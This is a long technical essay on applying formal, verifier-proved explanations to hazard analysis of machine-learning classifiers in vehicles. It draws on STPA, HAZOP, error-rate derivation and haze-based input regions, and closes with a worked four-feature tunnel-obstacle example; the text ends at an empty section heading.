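# Formal explanation methods for hazard analysis of machine-learning classifiers

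## Hazards, classifiers and the two kinds of explanation

In hazard analysis, safety engineers work out how a system could hurt someone and what in its design would let that happen, ideally before the system goes into use. Many of the systems they now analyse contain a classifier, a program that has learned from examples to assign each input, such as a camera image, to one of a fixed list of classes. If the classifier in a car misses a stopped lorry, the engineer has to identify which inputs cause that error. The error rate is not enough, because the engineer cannot tell from it what to repair or where to forbid the car to drive. Formal explanations may help. A formal explanation is a set of input features, such as pixels, for which a program has proved either that they force the classifier's output or that changing them can alter it.

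The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating a case of this kind since October 2024. It involves Tesla's driver-assistance system, "Full Self-Driving", which detects what is on the road using only cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary of the investigation's first phase, lists nine crashes in poor visibility such as glare or airborne dust, one of them fatal. In some of the crashes under review, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The system allegedly failed to detect how far its view had degraded and so did not warn the driver in time. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

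The investigation was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked which reduced-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise, and at what distance it detects and classifies objects in clear weather and in fog, smoke or glare. It defined reduced visibility as circumstances, beyond what wipers or headlights can clear, that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Glare therefore counts only when it prevents proper classification, so listing these conditions requires knowing when the classifier goes wrong.

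### From glare to collision

Safety engineers use "hazard" in more than one sense. Qi, Conmy and colleagues, in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, use it for a source of potential damage. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, defines it as a system state that, together with worst-case conditions around the system, will lead to a loss. Thomas's definition suits classifiers better because it separates the hazard from the error. A car moving towards an obstacle it has not detected is in a hazardous state, even if the driver then brakes in time, whereas the same detection error in a parked car endangers nobody.

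A failure is a classifier output that violates the safety requirement, whether or not harm follows. Not every wrong label is a failure. If a car brakes for pedestrians and cyclists alike, confusing the two may violate no safety requirement. A triggering condition is a circumstance in the operating environment that causes a failure. The term comes from ISO 21448, *Road vehicles* (2022), an international standard that covers hazards arising when nothing has broken. For example, the camera works and the computer runs its program correctly, but the function as specified or built is not good enough for the situation. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* paraphrases "triggering condition" as a specific condition of a driving scenario that initiates a system reaction which may end in a hazardous event.

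*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) sets out the links between such a condition and an unsafe action, which glare can illustrate. Suppose that low sun washes out part of the camera image. The training images contained few scenes like this one, so the network has a weakness that ordinary images never expose. Glare exposes it, and the network fails by reporting no vehicle. Many systems have a further check behind the network, perhaps a comparison with radar or a plausibility test that flags a vehicle vanishing between two frames. If the check catches the omission, the chain ends there. Otherwise the planning software holds the car's speed and the car moves towards an undetected obstacle, which is the hazard. A collision follows unless the driver steps in.

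An engineer can try to break this chain at any link. Losing a check also matters. Tesla began to drop radar in favour of cameras alone in mid-2021, which rules out the radar comparison. Burton counts an error as a safety-related failure only once it has got past the later checks. For analysing the network itself, a wider definition that includes errors caught by those checks is more useful, since a miss that radar happened to catch still points to a weakness in the network.

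### What the established methods need from a component

Engineers have traced chains like this for decades, using methods they developed for pumps, valves and relays. In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst goes through the system part by part, lists the ways each part can fail and predicts how each failure would affect the whole system. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a structured brainstorming method from the chemical industry, a team of experts combines guide words such as "no", "more" or "early" with the task of each element and asks what would happen if the element departed from its design intent in that way. In a fault tree, the analyst works in the opposite direction, from the accident down through AND and OR gates to the component events that could together produce it.

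Each of these methods requires someone to be able to say what a component should do and how it can fail. A valve, for example, can stick open or closed, and its maker may know how often it does. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that FMEA presupposes clear expectations of each part and measured rates of random failure, and that software has no such rates. Leveson and Thomas go further in *STPA Handbook* (2018), collecting accidents in which no component failed. One is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its landing legs, their sensors produced false signals, and the software registered a touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. The handbook argues for a rival method, so it has reason to choose such cases, but this one also shows an error that could be traced to a specific document.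 Engineers expected the false signals, but the software requirements, which people could read and correct, did not mention them.

A trained network has no such location. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) explain in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* that programmers used to write the rules that govern a system, whereas a machine-learning program derives its rules from data. A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units, and what it has learned is stored in the numerical weights between them. An engineer can inspect every weight without finding a line of design that states why this image produced "no vehicle". There is also no full specification to check the network against. Burton notes that the training data take its place, because nobody can write down the correct output for every possible image.

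Qi and colleagues adapted HAZOP to an underwater robot that finds its dock with a camera and YOLO, a widely used detection network. For the cause "no data from sensor", they could immediately list remedies, including a backup acoustic guidance system and a monitor for blank images. They also listed "misclassification" as a cause, but the system diagram contained nothing they could use to trace it further. They therefore added two levels to the analysis, one for how people build the model and one for its internals. At the first level, they could trace low accuracy to labelling mistakes or missing data. This helps explain low accuracy in general, but it does not show which images of the dock the network will miss.

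Burton's FMEA-style table for a pedestrian detector has the same limit. One row lists missed pedestrians as the failure, a lack of robustness to minor input changes as the cause, and a special form of training as the remedy. An engineer can use the table as a checklist of weaknesses, but the row doesn't identify which pedestrians the detector misses. In a November 2025 master's thesis, *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, Wan still found no mature method for identifying triggering conditions systematically. According to Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, makers of products with machine-learning parts rarely adopt methods such as FMEA, so many never reach this difficulty.

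### Classifiers, detectors and the operating domain

If the network has no readable design, the engineer can still study it as a mathematical function. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, defines a classifier as a function that maps every point of a feature space to one class. The features are the separate values that make up an input. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, each with its own range of brightness values. The feature space contains every image those values can form, and most of these images look like noise.

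A neural network usually computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. "No vehicle" therefore means that the score for "vehicle" was lower than the score for another class, and the failure can be analysed mathematically as a comparison between two numbers. Many networks rescale their scores so that they add up to one and look like probabilities, but an engineer should not treat them as probabilities without checking. Under Burton's test, about 80% of all objects detected with a score of 0.8 should really be there. Over-confident scores are among the weaknesses in the pedestrian table.

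A detector has a harder task than a classifier because it must locate objects as well as classify them. It typically produces a list of boxes, each with a position, a class and a score, and the software discards boxes whose score falls below a threshold. The system misses an obstacle, such as a lorry, when no remaining box covers it. The absence of a box is harder to express as a statement that a program could prove than a wrong class is.

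Whether a wrong output counts against the system also depends on the operating domain, the conditions in which its makers intend it to work, such as types of road, speeds, weather and light. Burton defines a safety requirement as a guarantee that the system must meet for every input that satisfies the assumptions about this domain, but concedes that nobody can prove this for all inputs of a realistic system. Nor does anyone know exactly how often each situation occurs on the road, so measured failure rates are approximate. If the domain includes driving into low sun, missing a lorry in the glare is a failure of the detector. If the makers exclude low sun, the car must be able to recognise it and return control to the driver, and NHTSA is investigating whether that function is adequate.

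### An estimate and a proof

Engineers who want to know why a network produced a certain output most often use saliency methods, which score every pixel or feature by its estimated influence on that one output. Software can display the scores as a coloured map over the image. Three approaches are common. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour and uses its coefficients as the scores. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to average how much the expected output shifts when one more feature takes its actual value. Other methods, made for neural networks, pass information about the output back through the layers to the pixels. For the missed lorry, such a map might highlight the washed-out patch, and the engineer would suspect that the sun caused the error. The suspicion may well be right, but the scores don't prove anything about other images.

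Formal explanations pick out a set of features instead of scoring all of them. A sufficient explanation of the missed lorry would be a minimal set of pixels that, held at their recorded values, force the output "no vehicle" whatever values the remaining pixels take within stated limits. A contrastive explanation would be a minimal set of pixels whose change, with everything else held fixed, can alter the output. An engineer can use the first to see which pixel values are enough to make the network miss the lorry, and the second to see where a change could correct the error or, in an image the network classified correctly, cause one.

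The proof comes from a logical solver or, for neural networks, from a verifier. A verifier takes a network, an input region and a statement, for example that the score for "vehicle" stays below the score for "empty road". The input region is the set of inputs over which the statement has to hold. Often it consists of all images in which no pixel differs from the recorded image by more than a fixed amount, the perturbation radius, written ε. The verifier then has three possible answers:

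- It proves the statement, which then holds for every image in the region, including all those that nobody has ever tested.
- It finds a counterexample, a particular image in the region for which the statement is false.
- It returns "unknown", because it ran out of time or because its approximations were too coarse to decide.

An "unknown" result from the verifier is not evidence either way. To test whether a set of pixels suffices for an output, the engineer fixes those pixels, lets the others vary within the region and runs the verifier. The computation required for these runs held the field back for years. Marques-Silva reports that medium-sized and large networks have been a challenge since 2019, and that recent progress came from replacing claims about the whole feature space with claims about a neighbourhood of one input, which existing tools for testing robustness can handle.

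A saliency map estimates influence, while a formal explanation proves a statement about an input region. Marques-Silva, who helped to develop the solvers behind the formal approach, considers this difference decisive and holds that methods without rigour cause distrust in safety-critical uses. Burton is less strict and includes heat maps as a supplement that can raise confidence in other evidence, even if they don't measure anything that leads directly to a failure.

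The proof is not obviously more useful than the unproven map. A region of slight pixel changes around one photograph of a lorry in glare may contain no other photograph of a lorry in glare. The theorem would then be true, but the engineer would learn almost nothing from it about low sun, whereas the map at least highlighted the right part of the sky. The value of a formal explanation to a hazard analysis depends on whether engineers can get from statements about pixels near one image to statements about conditions on the road, and on how much work that takes.

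The engineer first turns the hazard into a precise question about the classifier, then computes explanations of the dangerous error and extends them from single images to a set of failing inputs. Next, the engineer checks whether the guarantee still covers the detector and the vehicle in actual use. It makes sense to compare formal explanations with saliency maps as safety evidence, and both with certification requirements, only after this check.

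## Turning a hazard into a question about the classifier

A hazard is a state of a vehicle and its surroundings, while a verifier works on a network, an input region and a statement about output scores. An engineer can get from one to the other in four steps:

1. Name the hazard as a state of the whole system.
2. List the classifier errors that can contribute to it.
3. Rate each error by its worst credible consequence.
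4. Write each error as a condition on the classifier's outputs over a stated input region.

For example, a driverless vehicle inspects a railway tunnel with a forward-facing camera. A classifier labels each image "obstacle" or "clear", and the vehicle stops whenever the label is "obstacle". The analysis has two rows.

| Classifier error | State of the system | Consequence | Condition to prove for every image in the region |
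|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle present, output "clear" | Vehicle moves towards an undetected obstacle | Collision: severe | Score for "obstacle" is higher than score for "clear" |
| No obstacle, output "obstacle" | Vehicle stands in the tunnel without cause | Needless stop: minor, unless other traffic follows | Score for "clear" is higher than score for "obstacle" |

The verifier searches the region for a counterexample to the condition in the last column. For the missed obstacle, a counterexample is an image whose score for "clear" is at least as high as its score for "obstacle".

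Both rows are necessary because a classifier that answered "obstacle" to every image would satisfy the first condition, but the vehicle would never leave the depot. The two errors don't deserve equal effort, however. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for an airborne wildfire detector, where missing a fire is worse than raising a false alarm because a missed fire can cost lives. Severity can also vary within a row. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that overlooking a pedestrian may be harmless if they are on the pavement but fatal if they are in the car's path. In the tunnel, the engineer might therefore split the first row into obstacles on the track and obstacles beside it, each with its own region.

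### Finding the errors to put in the table

A classifier with two labels can be wrong in only two ways, but most systems have more classes and more parts, so analysts need a method that keeps them from overlooking something. One such method is HILLS, the three-level version of HAZOP that Qi and colleagues developed for their underwater robot. At the level of the whole system, the analysts combine the guide word "no" with the attribute "action" and consider what happens if the robot does nothing. The current would push it around, which is the hazard "erratic trajectory". The same hazard came up at several points in the system diagram, and Qi and colleagues consider such repetition a possible reason to deal with a hazard earlier.

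For the levels below, Qi and colleagues added guide words such as "wrong", "incomplete" and "perturbed", which refers to data that an attacker has altered. On the lowest level, they apply guide words to blocks of network layers. One row of the resulting table describes layers that extract the wrong features because of a badly chosen setting, which leads to wrong outputs. Like Burton's pedestrian table, the row doesn't identify the failing inputs, so an engineer can't give it to a verifier. The links between the levels are also weak. In HILLS, a guide word that appears on two levels is a hint that one deviation may cause the other, but Qi and colleagues concede that experts choose guide words subjectively. They also sketch a probabilistic network to quantify the links, but its probabilities are only illustrative.

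HAZOP rests on the assumption that problems arise only when something departs from the design intent. A learned component can be dangerous without any such departure. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, sort dangerous outputs by whether they are accurate and whether the developers could have expected them from their validation tests. This gives four modes:

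- **Expected and accurate.** After roadworks, a lane-keeping network correctly measures the distance to the lane markings, but they are the old markings, which no longer apply.
- **Expected with error.** Sensor errors that nobody allowed for make the lane boundary seem farther away than it is, and the car drifts out of its lane.
- **Unexpected and accurate.** A drone avoids a collision by banking left, the best action by the measure that guided its training. The oncoming pilot follows the rules of the air and banks right, into the drone's path.
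- **Unexpected with error.** A detector with good average results misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background.

An FMEA lists failures whether or not they endanger anyone, while the four modes cover only dangerous outputs, including some that aren't failures. If the requirement in the roadworks example is to measure the distance to the visible markings, the network satisfies it, and a verifier could prove that it does. The requirement is wrong, and the engineer has to correct it before writing any condition on the outputs. Smith and colleagues give little help with writing those conditions. They assume someone can derive a safety threshold for the component from the thresholds for the whole system, they leave aside interactions between components, and they offer the modes as a guide to thinking without claiming that they are complete.

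Burton, whose causal model the glare example followed, writes the safety requirement as a contract, with A for the assumptions about an input i and G for the guarantee on the output M(i):

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

The last column of the tunnel table contains the guarantees, and the input region takes the place of the assumptions. Filling in the contract is laborious. Burton explains that "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to serve as a guarantee until someone specifies what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and behind how much cover the system must detect one, and how many misses in a row it can tolerate.

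A verifier can prove such a contract over a small part of the operating domain. For the whole domain, Burton requires the contract to hold for a minimum share of inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, rather than for every input. Someone then has to decide how large that share must be.

### Deriving a tolerable error rate

Aviation already has a procedure for this, because its regulators tie the permitted frequency of an event to its severity. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, extends the procedure to a network that detects "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxies, so that the system can alert the pilots. The pilots also watch for the signs, so a missing alert counts as "minor", and official guidance allows 10⁻³ minor events per flight hour. A fault tree divides this allowance among the system's parts, leaving 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for unrecognised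 signs. Pai assumes two signs on an average flight and so halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000.

The network receives 12 images of each sign, and the software confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them. It follows that the system misses the sign when the network fails on 7 or more images. Let p be the probability of a miss in a single image. If the images are independent of one another, the probability of missing the sign is

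P = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to pick i images out of 12. This sum reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ at p ≈ 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, where the sum is only about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses one image in ten may thus be good enough, which is a surprisingly lenient result.

The requirement is lenient because it assumes independence, and consecutive video frames aren't independent. Whatever hides the sign in one frame will usually still be there in the next. In the extreme case, the network misses either all 12 images of a sign or none. The probability of missing the sign is then p, which at p = 0.1 is 500 times the allowance. Pai acknowledges that the assumption is false and defends using it only to set the requirement. To check that the finished component meets the requirement, Pai says engineers must test it on realistic,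 correlated sequences. These tests matter because a miss rate below 0.1 per image does not by itself establish how many signs the system will miss.

Shahbeigi and colleagues face the same problem with a car that keeps itself in the centre of its lane. They start from a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for the whole system and derive that the network must find more than 91% of the lane markings and that more than 99.5% of its detections must be correct. The derivation involves judgement. A model of errors that persist from frame to frame gives a minimum accuracy of 97.3%, but they settle on 88.9% after considering the system's other safeguards and the validation results. They also argue that developers cannot accept a certain rate of failures triggered by particular inputs and have to eliminate them, because such a failure will recur with every such input until someone repairs the network.

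A verifier can help find the inputs responsible for a hazard. But an engineer can't convert its proofs into an error rate without knowing how often inputs from the region they cover occur in use, so a safety case may well need both proofs and measured error rates.

### Choosing the input region

The widest possible region is the whole feature space. A proof over it would cover every possible input, and it can be the right choice for a classifier with a few features, such as speed and distance. For images it is nearly useless. Cheng, Huang and colleagues report in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* that verification over all pixel values always produced counterexamples, and that experts rejected them because the images, some without any texture, were too far from anything a camera records.

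A neighbourhood of radius ε around one recorded image avoids most of this. If ε is small, all the images in the neighbourhood look alike to a person and share one true label. Engineers can also give such a region directly to a verifier as upper and lower limits for each pixel. Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, describe how engineers can obtain larger regions by grouping similar images with the same label and verifying the network around the centre of each group. Engineers can also check for only one dangerous misclassification. But haze alters nearly every pixel, often by a lot, so a small ε excludes most haze, as it does most glare.

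Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, therefore build regions from physical changes such as haze, blur and contrast. Their formula for haze mixes each pixel value x with the colour of the haze, c:

x′ = (1 − h)x + hc

At h = 0 the image is unchanged, and at h = 1 it is a single uniform colour. The engineer gives the verifier the network, this formula, an upper limit for h and the opposite of the requirement, which is that some wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one. If no value of h satisfies all these constraints, the network classifies the image correctly at every haze level up to the limit. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features, but the region being checked has only one dimension, the haze level.

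The type of region can change which network an engineer would choose. On one traffic-sign image, a change of 0.002 per pixel made the first of two networks misclassify the sign, while the second withstood changes up to about 0.006 and so looked more robust. But in haze, the second network failed at h = 0.525 and the first only at 0.623. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a related case, in which two driving networks met every specification under ordinary verification, but one failed a specification when the verification included image changes such as motion blur.

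Verification also found a failure that testing had missed. To find the haze level at which a network first goes wrong, Paterson and colleagues repeatedly halved an interval and tested the network at the midpoint. This search is reliable only if the network, once wrong, stays wrong as the haze increases. For a picture of a truck, the search gave h = 0.365, where the network classified the truck as a bird. The verifier found an error at h = 0.0723, where the network classified it as a car. The network was correct again by h = 0.18, then failed again as the haze increased. This was a single image, and the two methods agreed on all 30 traffic-sign images. Still, a vehicle that passed a test in moderate haze could fail in lighter haze, which few test engineers would think to check.

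The haze in the formula is uniform, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Parameters from a simulator can make the region more physically realistic. Refaeli and colleagues' wildfire detector is meant to detect fires so distant that they are smaller than one pixel of an infrared sensor. Such a fire's appearance in the image depends mainly on the sensor's blur, which differs slightly from one unit to the next. Four numbers are enough to describe the appearance: two for the fire's position within the pixel, one for the spread of the blur and one for the fire's intensity. The detector's score must reach the alarm threshold for every combination of these numbers within set limits. Under a simpler requirement, only the intensity varies, and increasing it must never push the score below its starting value. The verifier solved all the intensity queries in under five minutes,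 but the four-parameter queries were much harder.

An engineer can interpret parameters like these. A counterexample is a particular blur and intensity, which the engineer can compare with the sensor's specifications. The true label is also certain, because the simulator added the fire to the image. The approach has two drawbacks. Verifiers could not process the manufacturer's blur function, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a second neural network to imitate it, and the proof applies to the imitation. They also set the lowest intensity at a level where tests had already shown the detector works, so the requirement excludes fainter fires, even dangerous ones.

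For the tunnel vehicle, a haze or dust region around images of obstacles at several distances would be a sensible start. The engineer can state the result in terms from the hazard analysis, and the verifier has a good chance of finishing because the region has only one parameter.

### Describing what an image shows

Each of the narrower regions starts from an image whose content somebody already knows, but a safety requirement usually covers content in general. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a network that must never suggest steering sharply left when the road bends sharply right. "Sharply left" can be written as an inequality on an output. But nobody can write constraints on pixel values that hold for all images of a right-hand bend and for no others, because a bend can appear at any position in the image, in any light and partly behind other vehicles. This difficulty is much of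 the reason for training a network to do the task.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the missing constraints with a second network. People label images by whether the road bends right, and the second network learns to predict these labels from the signals in the late layers of the steering network. The verifier then searches for signals that the second network classifies as a right-hand bend but for which the steering network outputs a forbidden direction. Using a network from Audi and images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, they proved that the steering network never outputs "far left" in a right-hand bend, but they could not prove that it never outputs "straight on".

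Even the successful proof holds only if the signals stay within the range that the training images produced, so a monitor has to check them while the car drives. The proof also doesn't cover right-hand bends that the second network fails to recognise. For some properties, such as whether there was traffic in the next lane, the approach failed. The second network did hardly better than chance at detecting this traffic, probably because the steering network had already discarded that information.

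After a physical change to a known image, a different output is a failure only if the true label stayed the same. In Paterson and colleagues' experiments, haze hardly affected accuracy on 50 km/h signs. This is not good evidence of robustness, because the two networks they examined for this effect assign a blank image to that class, so "50" was still counted as correct when the sign was no longer visible.

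In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) determined by experiment how far such a change may go. They used CV-HAZOP, a checklist of computer-vision hazards, to select eight kinds of image change, and had about 2,000 people try to recognise cars in the altered images. They then estimated how much degradation people tolerate before their performance suffers. On a scale where 0 means no visible loss, the limit for frost was 0.84. Up to that limit, a classifier must be at least as accurate as on the original images. They also propose a second requirement, that the classifier keep the answers it gave on the original images. This can be checked without labelling the images, but it is weaker for safety, because a classifier that misses an obstacle in both the original and the altered image still meets it.

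Hu and colleagues check their requirements by testing samples. Their limits are statistical, so an individual image within the limit may still be unrecognisable. A verifier would need the limit expressed as a bound on a quantity it can process, such as the haze level h, and the engineer would have to ensure that the obstacle stays visible everywhere within that bound.

Human sight is a reasonable standard for what an image shows, but collisions depend on what is on the track. If dust completely hides a fallen rock, no person could find it in the image, but the output "clear" is still wrong about the tunnel. The engineer can limit the first row of the table to images in which a person would recognise the obstacle. The remaining images need a separate requirement that the vehicle must slow down or stop when visibility in the camera image is shorter than its stopping distance.

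## Two kinds of formal explanation, worked on a small classifier

Once the engineer has written a failure as a condition on the classifier's scores over an input region, a solver can search for the features that produce it. A camera image has thousands of features, so the search is easier to follow on a classifier with only four.

Suppose that software in the tunnel vehicle reduces each camera image to four yes/no features: whether the object ahead contrasts well with its background, whether it is moving, whether it is large and whether there is glare. Yes counts as 1 and no as 0. The classifier computes

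score = 2·contrast + 2·motion + size − 4·glare

and outputs "obstacle" if the score is at least 1, otherwise "clear". Four yes/no features allow 16 inputs, which together form the input region. To keep things simple, assume that every input describes an obstacle that is really there, so that "clear" is always a failure.

Near the tunnel exit, the vehicle approaches a large rock that is lying still and is almost the same colour as the track bed. Daylight from the exit causes glare. The score is 0 + 0 + 1 − 4 = −3, so the classifier outputs "clear" and the vehicle keeps moving towards the rock.

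### The definitions

For this miss, a sufficient explanation is a minimal set of features whose recorded values force the output "clear". A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can turn the output into "obstacle" when only their values change. A set is minimal if removing any feature from it would make it lose this property.

In logical notation, let v be the recorded input, vᵢ the value of its feature i, R the input region and κ(x) the class that the classifier assigns to an input x. A set of features X forces the output if

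∀x ∈ R: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X) → κ(x) = κ(v)

In words, every input in the region that agrees with the recorded one on all features in X gets the same class. A set of features Y can alter the output if

∃x ∈ R: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i not in Y) ∧ κ(x) ≠ κ(v)

Here, a single input is enough if it differs from the recorded one only in features from Y and gets another class. *Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026) gives both conditions for the whole feature space. Writing R in place of that space allows smaller regions, such as a neighbourhood of one image.

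A minimal set can be larger than the smallest one. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) explains a classifier that predicts a US Congress member's party from 16 votes. For one Republican, it gives 30 sufficient explanations. All 30 are minimal, but only two have the smallest size, nine votes. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) treats finding a minimal explanation and finding a smallest one as separate problems for each type of model. The second can take far more computation.

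### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard way to find a sufficient explanation is the deletion algorithm. It starts by holding every feature at its recorded value, which trivially forces the output. It then frees the features one at a time, using the solver to check each time whether the output can now change. If it can, the algorithm holds that feature again; otherwise the feature stays free. Once every feature has been tried, those still held are a sufficient explanation.

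For the rock, addition can replace the solver. The output changes only if the free features can raise the score to 1 or more, so we only need to calculate the score with each free feature at its most favourable value, which is 1 for contrast, motion and size, and 0 for glare.

| Feature to free | Features still held | Best score the free features can reach | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Motion, contrast, glare | −3 | Leave size free |
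| Motion | Contrast, glare | 2 + 1 − 4 = −1 | Leave motion free |
| Contrast | Glare | 2 + 2 + 1 − 4 = 1 | Hold contrast again |
| Glare | Contrast | 2 + 1 = 3 | Hold glare again |

Freeing size can't raise the score because the rock is already large. Freeing motion as well can raise it, but not enough to change the output. If contrast is also freed, the score can reach 1 and the output can change to "obstacle", so contrast has to keep its recorded value. Glare has to keep its recorded value for the same reason. The algorithm returns {glare, low contrast}.

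If it tries contrast before motion, it leaves contrast free but has to hold motion, which gives {glare, still}. There is no other sufficient explanation. Every one must include glare, because removing glare alone makes the rock score 1. Glare isn't enough by itself, since a large, moving, high-contrast obstacle in glare also scores 1. Adding size to glare doesn't help, because size already has its most favourable value.

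The algorithm needs to try each feature only once. When it holds contrast again, it has found that the output can change if contrast, size and motion are all free. Freeing more features can only add ways for the output to change, so contrast will still be necessary at the end. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, base their proof of correctness on this property. They trace the algorithm to a 1991 method for finding contradictory constraints in linear programs, and mention a claim that it is implicit in John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* from 1843. Other algorithms can need fewer solver calls, but in the worst case the number of calls still grows in proportion to the number of features.

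The order of the features therefore decides which explanation the engineer sees. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, observed this with images of handwritten digits. When they freed pixels from the top left to the bottom right, the explanation consisted mostly of pixels at the bottom. When they started with the pixels far from the centre, the explanation looked more reasonable to a person. Both explanations were logically correct. In the tunnel, an engineer who runs the algorithm once and reads "glare and low contrast" might fit a brighter lamp to improve the contrast. Even then, the classifier would miss the rock, because a still, high-contrast rock in glare scores only −1.

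### Changes that would have avoided the miss

The engineer can start looking for contrastive explanations by changing one feature of the recorded input at a time. Without glare, the rock scores 1 and the classifier detects it. The rock scores −1 with high contrast, −1 with motion, and −4 if it is small, so {glare} is the only contrastive explanation with one feature.

No larger set that contains glare is minimal, so only combinations of the other three features remain. Contrast and motion together bring the score to 2 + 2 + 1 − 4 = 1, so {contrast, motion} is also a contrastive explanation. Size can't help in any combination. Both explanations are minimal, and {glare} is the smaller of the two.

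The deletion algorithm can also find these sets if it runs in reverse. It starts with all features free and fixes each in turn at its recorded value, freeing it again if the output can no longer change. The features left free at the end form a contrastive explanation. The algorithm returns {contrast, motion} if it fixes glare first, and {glare} if it leaves glare until last.

### How one list determines the other

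The rock now has two sufficient explanations, {glare, contrast} and {glare, motion}, and two contrastive ones, {glare} and {contrast, motion}. Each sufficient explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, and removing any feature from it would break this property. It is therefore called a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations. Each contrastive explanation is likewise a minimal hitting set of the sufficient ones.

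An engineer who knows only the contrastive explanations can therefore work out the sufficient ones. A set that meets both {glare} and {contrast, motion} must contain glare and at least one of contrast and motion, which gives the two sufficient explanations, {glare, contrast} and {glare, motion}. In the other direction, a set that meets both of these must contain either glare or both contrast and motion, which gives the two contrastive explanations.

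This relationship holds for every classifier. If a set X does not force the output, some change to features outside X can alter it, so at least one contrastive explanation lies entirely outside X. If a contrastive explanation lies entirely outside X, changing its features alters the output while X stays fixed, so X does not force the output. X therefore forces the output exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, derived this result from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis, which concerns finding the faulty parts of a system that does not behave as designed.

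A feature that can change the output by itself therefore appears in every sufficient explanation, as glare does here. Programs also use the duality to list all explanations of an output. For classifiers built from decision trees, Ignatiev and colleagues listed every explanation for each input in six datasets. The average number of sufficient explanations per input ranged from 1.8 to 59.2. Contrastive explanations were more numerous but usually smaller, often containing only one feature, so they are easier for an engineer to read.

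The theorem applies only to contrastive explanations that allow a change to any other class. With two classes this makes no difference. But if the tunnel classifier also had a class "bird", a change from "clear" to "bird" would count, even if the vehicle didn't stop for birds. The engineer can ask for changes that lead to one particular class, but the theorem doesn't cover them. A simple solution is to merge the classes into two groups, those for which the vehicle stops and those for which it doesn't, and explain the merged output.

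### Using the explanations in a hazard analysis

The sets {glare, low contrast} and {glare, still} each describe a candidate triggering condition. The classifier misses every low-contrast obstacle in glare, large or small, moving or still, and the engineer knows this without testing each case. The engineer can include both conditions in the hazard analysis, either to test on the vehicle or to exclude from its operating domain.

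The contrastive explanations are more useful for choosing a remedy. Removing glare alone would have avoided this miss, which suggests shading the lens or adding a sensor that glare doesn't affect. The explanation {contrast, motion} is less practical to act on because it would require the fallen rock to be moving.

Size is in none of the explanations, so it plays no part in this failure. A smaller rock in the same place would also have gone undetected. In *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), a set of lecture slides, Marques-Silva calls such features "absolutely unimportant". That is true of the recorded output, but size matters when planning a repair. Removing glare brings the score to 1 only because the rock is large. Without glare, the classifier still misses a small, still, low-contrast rock, which scores 0, and neither sufficient explanation covers that failure. A contrastive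 explanation holds the other features at their recorded values, so the engineer has to check the remedy on other obstacles before relying on it.

The explanations also depend on which inputs the engineer considers possible. The region so far contains all 16 combinations, but strong glare might wash out the image so much that high contrast never occurs with it. If the engineer removes those combinations from the region, the best score in glare is 2 + 1 − 4 = −1, and glare alone forces the miss. {contrast, motion} then no longer counts as a contrastive explanation, because it relies on an input that can't occur. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev list the assumption that every point of the feature space is possible as one of the field's open problems.

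A sufficient explanation can be too narrow when sensor values are continuous. Suppose the software measured glare on a scale from 0 to 1 and the rock's value was 1. The explanation would then cover only low-contrast obstacles with a glare value of exactly 1, which might never recur. But the best score with low contrast is 3 − 4·glare, which stays below 1 for every glare value above 0.5. "Low contrast and glare above 0.5" is therefore also a proven condition for the miss, and it covers far more situations. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* calls statements with such ranges interval explanations. The set {glare} identifies what to change, but not by how much. On this scale, the recorded rock's score is 1 − 4·glare, so a lens shade would have to remove the glare completely, which makes the remedy look less promising.

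### Where the definitions came from

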